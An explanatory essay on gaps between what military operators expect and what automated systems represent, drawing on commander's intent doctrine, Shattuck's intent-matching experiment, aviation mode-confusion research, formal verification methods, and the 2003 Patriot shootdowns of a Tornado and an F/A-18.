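# Human-machine mismatch in military teaming: what operators expect and what automated systems can model

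## What operators leave unsaid and what machines have to be told

In military work, human-machine mismatch is a gap between what an operator, of any rank, expects an automated system to do and what the system's software represents as its task. The system may be a missile battery, a drone, an autopilot or a decision aid, which is software that classifies, recommends or plans for someone who keeps the authority to decide. Two groups of researchers have studied the problem. Those studying military command asked how officers pass their intentions to one another and how much gets lost on the way, while those studying aviation safety asked why trained pilots kept being surprised by what the autopilot had done.

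The mismatch starts with short orders, which leave the listener to infer much of what the speaker expects. Suppose a platoon leader on a hill points and tells a corporal, "Watch that road." The leader expects her to work out the purpose of the task, its limits, when to abandon it, and what to report. The corporal knows that a supply convoy will come through at noon, so she assumes she is looking for mines and pays more attention to a man digging at the roadside than to a speeding truck. She assumes that she should not shoot or walk down to the road for a closer look, and that she should drop the task if someone attacks the platoon from behind. She will report the digging man at once but not a school bus, and will occasionally report that nothing has happened.

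If the same order goes to a small camera drone, it has to be entered as a strip of map, an altitude, an end time and a list of object types that trigger an alert. Those settings don't include the convoy. They also don't distinguish a man laying a mine from a man changing a tyre, unless an engineer foresaw the difference or the operator finds a way to enter it. The drone can therefore carry out the order exactly as entered and still miss the only thing the leader cared about.

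### Commander's intent

In orders to human subordinates, armies partly make up for what is left unsaid by including the commander's intent, a short statement meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, quotes the Army's 2012 doctrine, under which the statement gives the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the conditions that define the desired end state. Orders also include the intent of the commander two levels up, so a captain can see what the colonel's own superior wants.

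The statement is part of a wider philosophy, mission command, which gives the US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) its title. Commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them as much of the how as they can handle. They do this because the person on the spot is the first to see unexpected changes. The Lightning Press' *Mission Command*, a commercial publisher's page on the doctrine, mentions enemies who behave differently than expected, routes that become impassable and units that use up supplies at unexpected rates.

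Canadian usage differs a little from the American formula of 2012. Colonel Bernd Horn, in Stouffer and Farley's collection *Command Intent* (2008), describes the commander's intent as a personal expression of why the operation is happening and what it should achieve, and he includes acceptable risk. Stating the risk matters more for machines than for people, because a corporal can guess how much her leader would risk for a better view of the road, while a planning program needs a number or a rule. Under the American formula, the commander does not have to provide one.

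Holder cites Klein's count of 97 real intent statements, which ran from 21 to 484 words and often departed from the doctrinal format. Marine Corps University's *The Cmdr's Intent* ties a statement's length to how long the commander has worked with the subordinates and how much operational experience they have between them. By that rule, a new machine needs the longest statement. But a longer statement doesn't guarantee understanding, since Shattuck found in a study of four battalions that officers often misread their own commander.

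### Explicit and implicit intent

In their chapter of *The Operational Art* (2006), the Canadian defence researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann divide intent into explicit and implicit. Explicit intent is the stated objective and every elaboration of it, such as the order "watch that road" and whatever the leader adds if the corporal asks. Implicit intent is their term for what the commander leaves unexpressed for the sake of speed and assumes the subordinate understands. It rules out some actions and lets the subordinate choose among the rest.

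Pigeau and McCann argue that this works because soldiers absorb shared limits over a career. An open-ended task has infinitely many possible solutions, but law, professional standards and ethics rule out most of them. A commander who trusts subordinates to share these limits only has to say what to do. Without that trust, the commander must also say what *not* to do, which takes far longer because unacceptable solutions greatly outnumber acceptable ones. Pigeau and McCann had coalition partners and unfamiliar troops in mind, but operators normally face the same problem with a machine, which has to be told not to land on the road even though the corporal does not.

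In *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), Pigeau and McCann use the tactic of "working to rule" to show how much people ordinarily contribute beyond their instructions. Employees with a grievance do only what their written duties state, which can bring a business close to a halt because it depends on its staff to solve the many small problems that no rule covers. Simple automation always works this way, doing only what its instructions state.

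People also adjust how much they spell out. *The Operational Art* describes interviews by Peder Beausang with 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior commanders, who drew graphs of the effort they put into making their intent clear over a twelve-month operation. Most put in a great deal for the first four to six months and much less towards the end. Pigeau and McCann hypothesize that the commanders had grown confident that their subordinates understood them correctly. An operator may well do the same with a machine, but if the software has learned nothing in those six months, the shorter orders give it less information to work with.

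A well-known drawing of the common intent framework shows a pyramid, with a small tip of explicit intent resting on broader layers of personal, military and cultural expectation. Bryant, Blais and Baranski, writing in Stouffer and Farley's collection, note that several key parts of the framework still need empirical validation. They also warn of circular reasoning, in which common intent is used to explain good command and good command is used to prove common intent. The pyramid's proportions were therefore a conjecture in 2008, but the distinction between said and unsaid intent does not depend on them. Pigeau and McCann did not claim that the unsaid part could ever match completely. They wrote that full common intent would require a unit made up of clones of the commander.

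Holder listed what someone would have to tell a robot explicitly: the task and the reason for it, a map grid that human and robot share, the rules of engagement, the relevant parts of the plan, the positions of friendly, enemy and neutral people, and standing duties such as care for casualties. The robot would also have to be told what a change in the surroundings implies for the plan, which is much harder to write down than a grid reference. Holder noted that the operator is better off without the robot if preparing it takes more work than it saves.

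In 2017, Holder also judged that robots would not be able to use much implicit knowledge in the near term, and that engineers would have to code what was essential as rules. One part of that judgment is out of date, because software can now read an entire order and the manuals behind it. Holder had anticipated this possibility and asked how much a machine could gain from reading doctrine compared with living within it. The question is still worth asking, because what a particular platoon leader means by "watch" may not be written down anywhere.

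### Automation surprise, modes and silence

In aviation research, an automation surprise occurs when an automated system, working as designed, does something its operator did not expect. Sarter, Woods and Billings set out the idea in 1997. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) restates it with questions airline pilots asked about their automation: what is it doing now, why did it do that, what will it do next, how did I get into this mode? One pilot complained that "unless you stare at it, changes can creep in." The surprise can also be a failure to act, as when an aircraft flies past the point where the crew expected it to start its descent.

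Woods and Sarter describe how a gap opens between what the crew thinks the automation is set up to do and what it is actually set up to do. The displays usually contain the evidence, but crews generally notice the gap only when the aircraft behaves oddly, for instance by flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time left to recover. The risk is greatest when the system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the operator has an incomplete idea of how it works, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do.

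Many of these gaps involve modes, which are settings that change how a system responds to the same input. Suppose the drone over the road has a single button. In patrol mode, the button makes the drone hover, and in hover mode, it sends the drone back on patrol. When the battery falls below 30 per cent, the software switches by itself to a return mode, in which the button makes the drone land where it is. The operator has seen only the first two modes. He presses the button to get a steadier picture, and the drone lands on the road. He has made a mode error, an input that was correct for the mode he thought the drone was in. The software's switch to return mode was an indirect mode change, which Woods and Sarter define as one that the system makes on its own, based on its interpretation of earlier inputs, its internal logic and its sensor readings.

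Engineers can look for such cases before anyone flies. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby proposes writing two descriptions, one of the actual system and one of the operator's mental model of it. Each is a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. A program then searches for any sequence of events after which the two behave differently. For the drone, it would return a low battery followed by a button press, after which the operator's model predicts a hover and the system's description predicts a landing. The method depends on someone writing the mental model down correctly, and it cannot reveal that a rule is missing from both descriptions, such as "do not land where people can seize the aircraft".

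Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, separates two causes of surprise that need different remedies. An operator may have a faulty model of how the system works, which calls for training. Or the operator may have a sound model but lack, overlook or misread information about the system's current state. Woods and Sarter would find this account incomplete, since they treat surprises as breakdowns in coordination between crew and machine, and they report with some impatience that designers respond that the system "performed as designed". Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, still found two fundamentally divergent approaches in the literature, one focused on individual cognition and the other on cognition shared across people and equipment.

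A system's mode often determines whether it waits for permission, but the two are separate matters. Suppose the drone's software proposes to leave the road and follow a truck. Under an approval rule, the drone stays where it is until the operator agrees. Under a veto rule, it follows the truck after thirty seconds unless he objects. If he is busy on the radio and doesn't respond, the drone stays under the first rule and leaves under the second. A veto is therefore useful only to the extent that the operator can see the action coming and stop it. *How to make automated systems team players* treats these as two basic design requirements: observability, meaning that users can see what the automation is doing and will do next, and directability, meaning that they can redirect it fluently when they need to. Pigeau and McCann also worried about handing over authority for very fast actions, because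 the machine cannot accept responsibility for what it does and the commander remains answerable for decisions over which he now has less control.

### Four sources of mismatch

Orders to machines go wrong for several different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The simplest omission is an unstated condition. The leader wants the drone over the road unless the convoy takes the other one, but does not mention the exception. The software could easily have stored the exception if the leader had added one sentence, though it is hard to know beforehand which sentence will be needed.

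An order can also be complete and still depend on the machine's mode for its meaning. The drone's operator left nothing out when he pressed the button, but he did not know a fact about the machine, and a longer order would not have supplied it. The order that preceded a Patriot missile battery's shootdown of a US Navy jet in April 2003 was also complete, but its meaning depended on a mode.

Some goals the machine has no way to represent. Planning software typically ranks plans with an objective function, a formula that gives each plan a score. Let the drone's be

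score = a × (minutes of road in view) − b × (litres of fuel used)

where the operator chooses the weights a and b, both positive. A low orbit directly over the village gives 60 minutes of view for 10 litres. An orbit off to one side gives 50 minutes for 12 litres. The low orbit beats the other by 10a + 2b, which is positive whatever weights the operator picks. Now suppose that he wants above all to keep the villagers from noticing that anyone cares about the road. No setting of a and b expresses that, and the planner will recommend the low orbit every time. This is a case of misspecification: the true goal is missing from the set of goals the machine can consider. Telling the drone more is useless until an engineer adds a term to the formula.

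Lastly, instructions can conflict over time, as when the leader says at nine to stay over the road until relieved and at eleven to save fuel for the evening. They can also conflict between people, as when the platoon leader wants the drone over the road and the company headquarters wants the airspace clear for a helicopter. Even when every instruction is explicit and the machine can represent every goal, it still needs a rule for which instruction to follow. "Latest order first" and "highest rank first" are both easy to program, but both will sometimes be wrong. The corporal would get on the radio and ask. Standing guidance can conflict as well, and Pigeau and McCann concede that organizations have to work hard to keep legal, professional and ethical principles from giving their own members conflicting guidance.

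### Two pictures, both fallible

Pilots' questions about the autopilot concern the operator's understanding of the machine. Some machines also have a model of the operator, and it can be just as wrong. Any system that uses intent inference, estimating what operators are trying to achieve from their actions, words or settings, contains such a model. For example, when a drone operator drags his map towards a village to read a place name, the software may infer that he is interested in the village and turn the camera. To him the machine seems to be misbehaving, but the software has responded correctly to an intent he didn't have.

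Soldiers check that an order has been understood with a backbrief, in which the subordinate tells the commander in her own words what the order means and how she plans to carry it out. Holder suggests using the technique with robots, so that the operator can confirm the goal and priorities before and during the mission. A backbrief will catch a wrong road or hour, but it helps less with things the software doesn't represent at all, because the drone can only read back what it stores. "Road 4, until 14:00, alert on vehicles" is an accurate backbrief, and the operator has to notice for himself that it leaves out digging. Experience may not alert him to the omission either, because the corporal and the drone send the same report on a morning when nobody digs.

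## How often officers read their own commander correctly

Real subordinates understand their commander much less reliably than the ideal subordinate people may have in mind when they judge a machine. Lawrence Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000) describes an experiment on US Army company commanders. Each had a full written order and a week to work on it, then had to decide what to do when the plan no longer fit the situation. On Shattuck's stricter count, they did what their own battalion commander wanted about a third of the time.

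### Two weeks of planning and two surprises

Four active-duty battalions took part: two armour, one mechanized infantry and one ground cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack, based on a scenario from the Army's National Training Center in California. He and his staff had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to him. The battalion commanders knew the research was about intent, while the company commanders thought the exercise was practice in writing orders.

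An investigator read the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something blocked the companies from completing their mission, although they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, they had completed the mission easily and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck judged that the intent statement contained enough information to decide what to do in both situations.

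*Communication Of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes a study in which the battalion commander first said what he expected each company commander to do. The company commanders then thought aloud on video as they made their decisions. The battalion commander watched the tapes and judged whether each response matched his own. Former battalion commanders also watched the tapes as neutral observers.

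Sixteen company commanders each faced two situations, giving 32 episodes, and the battalion commanders counted 17 of them as matches, or 53 per cent. In three of the 17, the company commander stayed where he was, as his superior wanted, but only because he had misinterpreted the information in front of him. In three more, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Removing these six leaves 11 matches out of 32, or 34 per cent.

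### Right answers for the wrong reason

The coincidences matter to anyone scoring a machine. A unit stays put if nobody decides anything, and many automated systems have a similar default. Suppose the drone over the road hovers whenever its software cannot classify what the camera sees. A convoy stops below, the platoon leader wants the drone to stay with it, and the drone hovers because the software has failed to recognize the trucks. An evaluator who compares only the drone's action with the leader's wish will record a success, even though the drone will keep hovering in the same place when the convoy drives on.

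Shattuck could identify the coincidences because he had the officers' reasoning on tape. Someone testing a machine needs either a log of the goal and inputs that led to the action or a second situation in which the default is wrong. An explanation the software writes afterwards is weaker evidence because it may not come from the process that chose the action.

The case for removing the three lenient matches is weaker. Keith Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?*, argues that the battalion commanders seem to have judged whether a subordinate chose the same course of action, when they could have asked whether his choice fell within the bounds of their intent. An officer thinking along the right lines may well pass that second test. Stewart adds that some of the 15 rejected responses might pass too, but nobody checked. Restoring the lenient matches gives 14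 out of 32, or 44 per cent. If all 15 rejected responses were also acceptable, the total would be 29. That is unrealistic, because some of those officers made plain tactical errors, but the share of acceptable decisions was probably higher than 34 per cent.

The strict count suits cases where other units need to predict what a unit will do, and the looser count suits a unit working alone. If a neighbouring unit has planned around a particular move, a different move can do harm even when it falls within the commander's intent. Shattuck's example of too much freedom is Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, in which Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders great independence and one whole brigade watched while two others fought for an objective.

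### What the better readers did

The company commanders who matched their superior began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and intent statement in the battalion order and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighbouring commanders before acting. Those who did not match their superior generally did not mention the intent statement.

Some misses had causes other than misreading the commander's intent. One officer decided to reposition his company when there was no time, and the enemy would have hit its flank as it moved. A few officers would not act without more information. Others did not consider the reports they had on enemy units. Some kept to their assigned mission even when an event in an adjacent area endangered the battalion's larger objective.

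In some cases, the battalion and company commanders disagreed about what a doctrinal term meant. If they define "delay" differently, to use Shattuck's example, the subordinate may make the wrong decision without either of them noticing why. A longer intent statement would not necessarily help, because it could use the same word. A machine given the official glossary would have a single definition that might differ from this commander's.

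The company commanders had served under their battalion commander for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no link between time together and matching. With only sixteen officers, he could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result is a reason for caution about explaining less as the months pass, as the commanders in Beausang's interviews did.

### Written intent and an irritated reply

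The officers who ignored the intent statement may not always have missed much. Most of the 97 statements that the psychologist Gary Klein collected were between 76 and 200 words long, but their main weakness was their content. Klein sorted the contents of 35 statements from field exercises into seven categories: the higher purpose, the desired outcome, the sequence of the plan, the reasons for the plan, key decisions, anti-goals (outcomes to avoid) and constraints. According to Stewart, 34 of the 35 described the desired outcome, but only eight gave the higher purpose. More than a third of the content was about the plan, which the order already covered elsewhere.

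Klein suspected that some purposes were missing because nobody in the exercise was playing the division or corps above the brigade. Anti-goals were the rarest category, and the habit of leaving them out would be a problem with machines that have to be told what not to do.

Shattuck reproduces a statement of intent by a brigade commander who prided himself on making his intent clear and doctrinal. It runs to more than 200 words, most of which assign tasks to each subordinate unit, such as securing a particular hill, blocking at a given place, or enveloping the enemy's advance guard. At a later briefing, a battalion commander asked him to clarify his unit's mission. Somewhat frustrated, the brigade commander told him to "take care of this", because otherwise another task force would not be able to get through. Shattuck thought this was arguably a much clearer statement of intent than the written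 one. It gave the battalion commander one priority and the reason for it, so he would know what to protect if the rest of the plan failed.

Shattuck and Woods explain the weakness of the written version by distinguishing a path from a state. A path is a sequence of steps to the end, and a planner can add contingency steps for obstacles he foresees. The path offers no way around an unforeseen obstacle, so the subordinate needs to know the end state and the limits within which he may look for another route. Army doctrine favoured states, but the statements in the study often contained very specific paths.

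The Canadian officer Matthew Rolls, in *Commander's Intent Redux* (2025), cites the 34 per cent figure in arguing that his army should drop the separate intent paragraph. He proposes putting the purpose in the mission statement and giving a reason for every subordinate's task, for example to seize a crossing so that another battalion can pass through. This is close to what the irritated brigade commander did. Klein's count supports Rolls, since most of the intent paragraphs left out the purpose. Shattuck's tapes are some evidence against his proposal, because the successful officers were the ones who referred to the intent statement. But Shattuck did not test orders that lacked an intent statement, so his results cannot settle the argument.

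### How far to trust the figure

The 34 per cent figure is rough. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval, which assumes the 32 episodes were independent, would run from about 20 to 52 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger because each company commander supplied two episodes and each battalion commander judged eight.

The battalion commander may also be an inconsistent judge of his own intent. He wrote his intent statement during the planning week but said what he expected his subordinates to do only after reading the situation report, so part of what they failed to predict may have been a new decision. Nobody asked him the same question again a month later to check whether his answer would change. Anyone who uses a commander's verdict to score a machine should first measure how consistent that verdict is, because otherwise the machine could be marked wrong when the commander has changed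 his mind.

The exercise took place in garrison, with no enemy fire or fatigue, and every situation was outside the plan. The officers presumably succeed much more often when a plan is holding. But situations outside the plan are not necessarily rare. Shattuck and Woods cite a field study of technicians working with an expert system, a program that guides its user through a diagnosis. In 78 per cent of cases, solving the problem correctly meant departing from the predetermined plans and procedures.

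The result may also partly reflect American command habits. Stewart describes a survey in which 30 British and 30 American army officers said what mattered most to them as commanders. Over 80 per cent of the British chose the higher commander's intent and none chose the assigned task. Among the Americans, 40 per cent chose the intent and roughly 30 per cent the task. Stewart suspects that American commanders tend to look for a particular solution, while British commanders set boundaries. This would lower an American match rate, but he presents the idea as a starting point for research.

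### Later experiments

Later researchers worked on better measures and on training, but the studies described here did not repeat Shattuck's test. In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) had commanders and subordinates rank courses of action in a simulated law enforcement task, and measured shared intent by the correlation between the two rankings.

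A ranking gives more information than a yes or no. A common formula for the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of options and d is the difference between the two ranks of each option. Suppose the platoon leader ranks four options for the drone: stay, follow the truck, return, land. A subordinate who swaps the top two gets 0.8, although he would count as a plain miss if the evaluator compared only first choices. One who agrees on staying but puts the other three in reverse order gets 0.2, although he would count as a match. The second subordinate resembles Shattuck's coincidences, and his low score shows that the agreement may not last beyond this situation.

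Winner and colleagues also found that when missions changed unexpectedly, commanders and subordinates agreed more if the intent statement gave the values for setting priorities than if it prescribed specific actions. This fits the distinction between paths and states. *Commander's Intent and Distributed Collaborating Teams* reports another experiment, in which team process was better when the statement contained an authoritative expression of the goal. However, a team can work together smoothly even when it has misread the commander's intent.

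Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tested a training method on 166 soldiers in 49 teams. The leader describes a situation, adds a series of "what if" changes and asks subordinates what they would do and why. The researchers had learned from interviews that many commanders asked one "what if" after another without discussing the reasons, so they designed a pocket card to slow commanders down. A commander's expectations extend well beyond tactics. One sample scenario, for example, concerns a soldier with marital problems.

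After 45 to 75 minutes of discussion, subordinates' answers matched their leader's significantly better than before, and 70 per cent of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from answering similar questions twice or from talking for an hour about any topic. Some teams were also temporary, with a randomly chosen leader. The training looks promising, but the researchers did not test whether it improves decisions when a plan fails.

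### Backbriefs and the taped comparison

Armies already have routine ways to check understanding. *I Don't Know What I've Said*, an article in the business magazine Chief Executive, links the intent statement to two of them, the confirmation brief and the backbrief. In a confirmation brief, subordinates repeat their understanding of an order as soon as they receive it. The backbrief comes later, once they have made their own plan, so it can also expose a bad plan by someone who understood the order correctly.

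All the company commanders in Shattuck's study had given a backbrief, but the mismatches still occurred. He had no comparison group without backbriefs, so nobody can say how many other misunderstandings the backbriefs caught. A backbrief usually covers the plan both officers expect to follow, and they can agree on every step of it while having different views about what to save if it fails. Shattuck and Woods therefore suggest checking understanding by applying the intent to hypothetical situations.

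Shattuck turned his experiment into a training method. The battalion's executive officer, its second-in-command, writes three to five situation reports in which the plan no longer fits but the commander's intent still holds. The commander reasons aloud on video about what he would expect from each subordinate, and the subordinates record what they would do and why. They then watch the tapes together. The executive officer has to check whether the actions match and also look for differences in how the commander and subordinates understand doctrine, how much uncertainty they tolerate and how heavily they rely on the written order. Shattuck predicted dramatic improvement. His evidence was that all four battalion commanders found the exercise worthwhile and said they had learned a great deal.

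An operator could test the drone in a similar way by running its software on a recording of a man digging at the roadside, but someone would first have to think of testing that situation.

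## The Patriot order that fired a missile, April 2003

On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the officer directing the batteries had only told them to ready their launchers in case he decided to fire, but the batteries were in a mode in which ready launchers fire automatically. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, studied the shootdown at the Army's request.

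A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. Several batteries report to a battalion command post, where the tactical director sits. The radar follows each object in the sky as a track, and the software classifies the track, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorizes the shot (an approval rule). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (a veto rule). Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

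A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and a wrong classification is more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using automatic mode. But crews switched to it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for people to control each engagement directly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

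### A rule too broad for Iraq

Ten days before White's death, another Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Tornado had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, shortly before three in the morning. The Patriot crew's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

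The software had applied its classification rule correctly. The rule's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The crew took the symbol on the display to mean that an Iraqi missile was about to hit them, but the software had determined only that the object flew like some anti-radiation missile and did not respond to IFF. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. But tighter criteria could delay the recognition of a weapon nobody knew Iraq had, a risk the published summary does not estimate.

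Other evidence weighed against the classification. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing" reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, so Iraq had little to launch one from, although a crew could not have been sure of that in the first days.

The Patriot crew also had little information about the surrounding airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, that gave no warning in the cockpit, so its crew did not know to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. Waiting would probably have saved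 the Tornado's crew, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed the failed transponder among eight contributory factors, which also included the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. The longer list is more useful because repairing transponders would not protect the next aircraft whose transponder fails.

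In the Tornado case, the crew launched the missile themselves, and nobody misunderstood an order. Requiring human approval would not have helped unless the person approving could check what the display showed.

### Launchers on standby

Hawley writes that after the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no battery could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, this turned the veto rule back into an approval rule. But the act that released a missile was now a change of launcher status, whose name suggested preparation.

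On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. It fired a PAC-3, Patriot's newest interceptor, which switches to its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found White's jet instead of a ballistic missile.

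Hawley had read the inquiry documents, but he published this version 14 years later, and other accounts differ. In his earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile, which would mean that the radar was tracking a real object. Central Command's summary is closer to the earlier version. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command center, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also reported a missile, and the matching reports made everyone more confident. The second battery concluded that the missile was heading for its own position and the unit it was defending.

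Agreement between two radars can be much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each radar reports a false missile on one night in a hundred. If the errors are independent, both radars will report one on the same night about once in ten thousand nights. If both errors have the same cause, such as the same classification rule applied to the same jet, this will happen about once in a hundred nights.

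The accounts also differ about the order. The Washington Post reported that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles, in which case there was no misunderstanding. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the center ordered the battery to launch status, that two missiles then launched, and that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. The NBC report fits Hawley's account better, although it does not mention automatic mode. All the accounts agree that the supposed missile was a false identification, but the claim that an order to prepare caused the launch rests mainly on Hawley.

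### One row out of eight

We can reduce Hawley's account to three facts with two possible values each, which gives eight states. In the table, "track" means a track that the software has classified as a ballistic missile to engage. The director's column shows what he expected a battery in each state to do when he had not told anyone to fire.

| Engagement mode | Launcher status | Track present | What the director expected | What the system did, or would do |
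|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Standby | No | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Semi-automatic | Standby | Yes | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | No | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | Yes | Hold fire | Hold fire until an operator authorizes the shot |
| Automatic | Standby | No | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Automatic | Standby | Yes | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Automatic | Ready | No | Hold fire | Hold fire |
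| **Automatic** | **Ready** | **Yes** | **Hold fire** | **Fire (the mismatch)** |

The order switched the launchers from standby to ready while the batteries were in automatic mode and a track was present. Hawley says that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, what readying the launchers would do. A clear display or a report from the batteries would have solved the first problem, and more practice or a less misleading name for the order would have solved the second.

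The seven matching rows help explain how a commander could miss the danger. With the launchers on standby, a battery behaves the same in automatic mode as in semi-automatic mode, so the safeguard also hid which mode the battery was in. A crew could bring launchers to ready every night and see nothing unexpected as long as no track was present. If the missile had been real, the battery would still have fired before the director meant it to, but people would probably have counted that as a success. Similarly, the company commanders in Shattuck's study stayed where their superior wanted them, but for the wrong reason.

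### What a comparison of models can find

Rushby's method of comparing a system with its operator's mental model would find this mismatch quickly. Both descriptions start in automatic mode, with the launchers on standby and no track. When a track appears, the battery holds its fire in both. Then the launchers go to ready. The battery now fires in the system's description but still waits in the director's model, so the program reports those two events as a counterexample. It would also find the reverse sequence, in which the launchers go to ready before the track appears.

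More formally, the program follows pairs of states (m, u), where m is the state of the machine and u is the state of the user's model. An event e moves both at once:

(m, u) → (M(m, e), U(u, e))

M and U are the rules that determine each description's next state. With eight states on each side, the program has at most 64 pairs to check for differing predictions. Real systems have far more, so the search needs a computer.

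Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), extended this kind of analysis to the display and the user's task. They allow the user's model to be much simpler than the machine, provided it separates all the states that the user has to tell apart to do the job. They look for three kinds of fault:

- The user's model puts the machine in one mode when it is actually in another.
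- The user can trigger a change that the model leaves out.
- The model promises a change that the machine will not make.

The order "ready" makes a Patriot battery in automatic mode fire at a track, while a battery in semi-automatic mode waits. A director could reasonably treat all batteries on standby as the same, since none of them can fire, but this simplification would fail Degani and Heymann's test. If the director's display showed only tracks and launcher status, training alone could not have enabled him to predict the result. He would also have needed to see the mode or ask for it. Hawley doesn't describe what the display showed.

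The method would not have revealed that the track was false, because the track is an input to both descriptions, and the descriptions can match on how the battery will respond even when there is no missile. It also would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown, where the crew knew what the system would do when they fired and the mistake was in the classification rule. The method does not measure how likely a mismatch is or how many seconds an operator has to correct one.

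The analysis also depends on someone describing the procedures that crews actually use. Commanders introduced the standby arrangement during the ten days between the two shootdowns, so an analyst working from the pre-war manual would have had no reason to include it. Someone would have had to repeat the analysis in the middle of a war. That was feasible, since eight rows fit on a whiteboard, but someone would first have had to realize that a precaution could create a new hazard.

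### The director and the system around him

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general officer reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch. The board thought he had enough evidence to terminate it. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias.

The timing supports Hawley. According to press reports collected in *Nathan Dennis White* (2004), Navy officials told White's father that his son had radioed that he saw two missiles launch. The missiles destroyed his plane in less than ten seconds. In that time, the director would have had to notice a launch he hadn't intended, start doubting a track that others had confirmed, and get an abort order to the battery. A Central Command spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the recommendation apparently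 had no effect.

The board's view still has some merit, since the director had authority over the batteries and should have known what mode they were in. But a reprimand would leave his successor at risk of the same mistake. The Army could have removed that risk by making a battery return to semi-automatic mode whenever its launchers came off standby, or by replacing "ready" with an order that plainly meant permission to fire. Reverting to semi-automatic would have delayed the response to a real missile by a few seconds, while a new phrase would have had almost no downside.

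Hawley's main criticism of the design is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-none. It has few of what he calls "decision leverage points", places where an operator can influence an engagement while the software is running it. Putting the launchers on standby was a makeshift leverage point, but it could only stop everything or release everything. An operator could not use it to make the battery prepare for a particular track and then wait.

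An Army briefing in July 2003, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), conceded that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills officers needed to keep track of the wider air picture. According to Hawley's 2007 report, operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but operators' training did not cover this. Units instead learned a culture of "trusting the system without question".

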